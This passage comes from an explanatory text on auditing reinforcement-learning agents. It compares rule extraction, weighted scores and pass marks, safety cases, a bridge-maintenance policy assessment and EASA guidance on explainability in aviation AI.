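Liu compared two CartPole agents whose rule sets had an overlap of 0.58, close to the average of 0.56 over all 28 pairs. Overlap is the number of shared rules divided by the number of distinct rules across both sets. The two agents' rules recommended the same action in all 77 combinations that both sets covered. Yet in 10,000 new states, half from each agent's runs, the agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time. Always guessing each agent's more common action in its own states would have been right 51.3%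 of the time. Liu tested only this pair, so other pairs might agree more often.

The thresholds for keeping a rule explain part of this. If two agents choose between two actions in the same set of states, and each follows a shared rule in 70% of them, the agents could agree in as few as 40% of the states. If their exceptions were independent, they would agree in 58%.

The choice of states matters too. In states from the second agent's runs, the first agent chose one action 4,994 times out of 5,000, while the second split its choices almost evenly. The reverse happened in states from the first agent's runs. Agreement of about 50% was therefore unavoidable in both sets of states. An auditor who wants to know whether an updated agent behaves like an approved one should compare their actions in states from both agents' runs, not just their extracted rules.

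Liu recommends reporting the six results side by side and never averaging them, because an average can hide a decline. In another of Liu's experiments, when CartPole agents had to follow their own extracted rules during training, the rules' average coverage rose from 48% to 76%, but their match with the agent's choices fell from 89% to 68%. The mean of the two figures rose from 68% to 72%, which looks like an improvement, but the average game score, with the rules still in control wherever they applied, fell from 327 to 272.

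### Weighted scores and pass marks

The same problem is more serious when one of the numbers measures violations. Suppose robot A delivers 99% of its samples and enters the forbidden strip in 5% of runs, while robot B delivers 90% and enters the strip in 0.1%. If deliveries and violation-free runs have equal weight, A scores (99 + 95)/2 = 97 and B scores (90 + 99.9)/2 = 94.95, so A ranks higher even though it enters the strip in 50 times as many runs.

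B would score higher than A if violation-free runs had more than 65% of the weight. But if A entered the strip in only 1% of runs, still ten times as often as B, that weight would have to exceed 91% for B to score higher. As with a fixed penalty in training, the right weight depends on the agents, so nobody can choose it reliably in advance. Percentages also make rare disasters look harmless. For example, the bridge policy would score 96 out of 100 for avoiding failures.

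The alternative is to set a pass mark for each constraint and rate competence separately, so that skill can't make up for a failed constraint. Competence also needs a minimum rating, or a robot that never leaves the laboratory would pass.

A test should rarely pass an agent that exceeds the violation limit or fail one that is well within it. Suppose the limit is a violation rate of 1%, and the test requires 300 runs without a violation. An agent with a true rate of 2% would pass only 0.2% of the time, but a good agent with a rate of 0.5% would fail 78% of the time. A test of 3,000 runs that allows up to 20 violations is fairer. The good agent passes about 92% of the time, and an agent with a rate of 1% or more still passes less than 5% of the time.

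The best argument for a single score is that a strict limit can cause more harm than it prevents. In 10,000 deliveries, robot A enters the strip 490 times more often than robot B but delivers 900 more samples. If failing to deliver a sample does more than 54% as much harm as entering the strip, on average, then A is safer for the hospital as a whole, but it would still fail a 1% limit. A limit also contains a hidden weighting, because it treats a rate of 0.99% as acceptable and 1.01% as unacceptable whatever the benefits. A score at least makes the weights visible, so people can dispute them.

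This argument is sound if the score adds up estimated harm instead of percentages, and if there is evidence for the size of each harm. It is weaker when the people at risk, such as visitors on the stairs, don't share the benefits, and it doesn't apply when the limit is a legal duty. In most audits nobody has measured the harms well enough, so a pass mark is the better default. A score is still useful for ranking the agents that pass.

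### Safety cases

A pass mark doesn't show whether the tests were relevant. A safety case is a written argument that connects a safety claim to its evidence and records the remaining doubts. For the sepsis policy, one claim could be that a patient's vasopressor dose almost never jumps from none to the maximum. The argument would be that the policy's treatments in every modelled state determine how often this happens, and the evidence would be the exact probability from a model checker. One doubt would be that the policy might treat individual patients differently from the cluster averages in the model.

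*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case on assurance, applies the idea to explanations. It imagines a trial in London airspace in which an agent recommends turns and changes of altitude, and a human controller decides whether to pass them on to pilots. The claim is that the agent's behaviour is explainable enough for controllers, engineers and regulators. The case suggests four lines of argument:

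- An analysis of the reward components shows which priorities the agent has learned.
- Explanations help controllers without adding too much to their workload.
- Monitoring reveals when the agent leaves the conditions in which it has proved competent.
- People with clear responsibilities review problems and can stop the trial.

A real safety case would also have to answer two doubts about the agent. It was trained on complete data, but live radar data may be late or missing. If the reward function prioritizes the wrong things, the agent will be consistently wrong in ways that explanations may not reveal.

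The argument about monitoring needs particular caution because it relies partly on the agent's value estimates and action probabilities, which gave little timely warning when the CoinRun agent missed the coin. A safety case should therefore include a test of whether these signals warn of the failures that matter.

The main weakness of safety cases is that a well-written argument can be convincing even when the agent is unsafe. Researchers could measure this by giving reviewers safety cases for sound agents and for agents with planted faults, and counting how many of each they approve. Researchers could also use the same agents to test weighted scores and pass marks.

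### An assessment of the bridge policy

The bridge policy has enough published results for a complete assessment. The 1% limit is an assumption here. In practice, the road authority would have to set it before seeing any results.

| Part | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over 20 years in Gross's model, the policy keeps all three bridges from failing and stays within budget. |
| Threshold | The probability that any bridge fails is at most 1%. |
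| Constraints | Failed. The probability is 3.55%, and a better policy could reduce it to 0. The simulator prevents overspending, so the results don't show whether the policy would respect the budget by itself. |
| Competence | Weak. A bridge falls to poor condition in 36.2% of runs, which is also avoidable. Average spending is unknown. |
| Evidence | An exact calculation based on the trained network's own choices, for one network and one model. |
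| Conflict resolved | Bridge 1's rating has a steep gradient, but a coarser rating does no harm. The two tests answer different questions. |
| Conflicts unresolved | The policy may neglect bridge 3, but nobody has reported each bridge's failure probability. False dates double the risk, either because the policy saves money near the end or because it trained poorly for those years. |
| Doubts | Gross invented most of the deterioration rates. The simulator cancels all of a year's maintenance if the chosen actions cost too much, which may cause some of the failures. |
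| Conditions of use | Research within the model only, with no decisions about real bridges. |
| What would overturn it | A failure probability of 1% or less after a change to the simulator so that it cancels only as many repairs as necessary, or an error in the calculation. |

Whether the policy passes depends on the limit. With a 5% limit it would pass, but not by a safe margin. If errors in the deterioration rates had as large an effect here as in the earlier example of a neglected bridge, the true failure probability could be about 6%.

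None of the saliency results affects the verdict, because the calculation already includes the consequences of every choice the policy makes in the model. The explanations are more useful for deciding what to fix in the policy. For example, if bridge 3 caused most of the failures, designers could train the agent on more runs in which that bridge starts in bad condition.

### What aviation regulators ask for

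Aviation regulators also want explanations, but different ones for different people. According to Mehmeti and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguished between explanations for developers, for users, and for governance and maintenance after operation.

EASA's latest document on the subject is a draft, Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI, from June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it extends the agency's guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no human present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an unofficial summary from 2026, reports that the draft now has two categories:

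- Operational explainability gives users the right information, in the right detail, at the right moment.
- Development explainability gives engineers, certifiers and accident investigators a detailed technical view.

In the air traffic teaching case, an explanation that would suit a controller is that the agent recommended a left turn because another aircraft was closing from the right, and would not have done so if that aircraft had been 5 nautical miles further away. An engineer might instead need the reward components behind the recommendation. An investigator would also need a reliable record of what the agent received as input, what it recommended and what the controller did. Liu's tests of trace integrity address part of that need, but they can't explain the agent's choice.

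In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. It suggests asking applicants how they handle explanations, alerts, overrides and training, and whether the role they expect people to play is realistic. It also suggests that authorities ask themselves what documentation, test evidence and audit access they need.

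None of this is binding yet. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet published its responses to the comments, and that a second proposal will apply the rules to individual areas of aviation.

The draft also appears to allow a limited form of the trade-off that a single score makes. According to the unofficial summary, a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance requirement one level lower. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and the requirement could not fall below a fixed minimum.

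EASA's conference paper takes a similarly graded approach to AI-based tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need approval if someone independently checks everything it produces, but it should be approved if safety work relies on its unchecked results. By the same reasoning, an auditor who relies on a language model's summaries of an agent's behaviour without checking each statement should first show that such summaries are reliable, for instance by testing them with planted faults.
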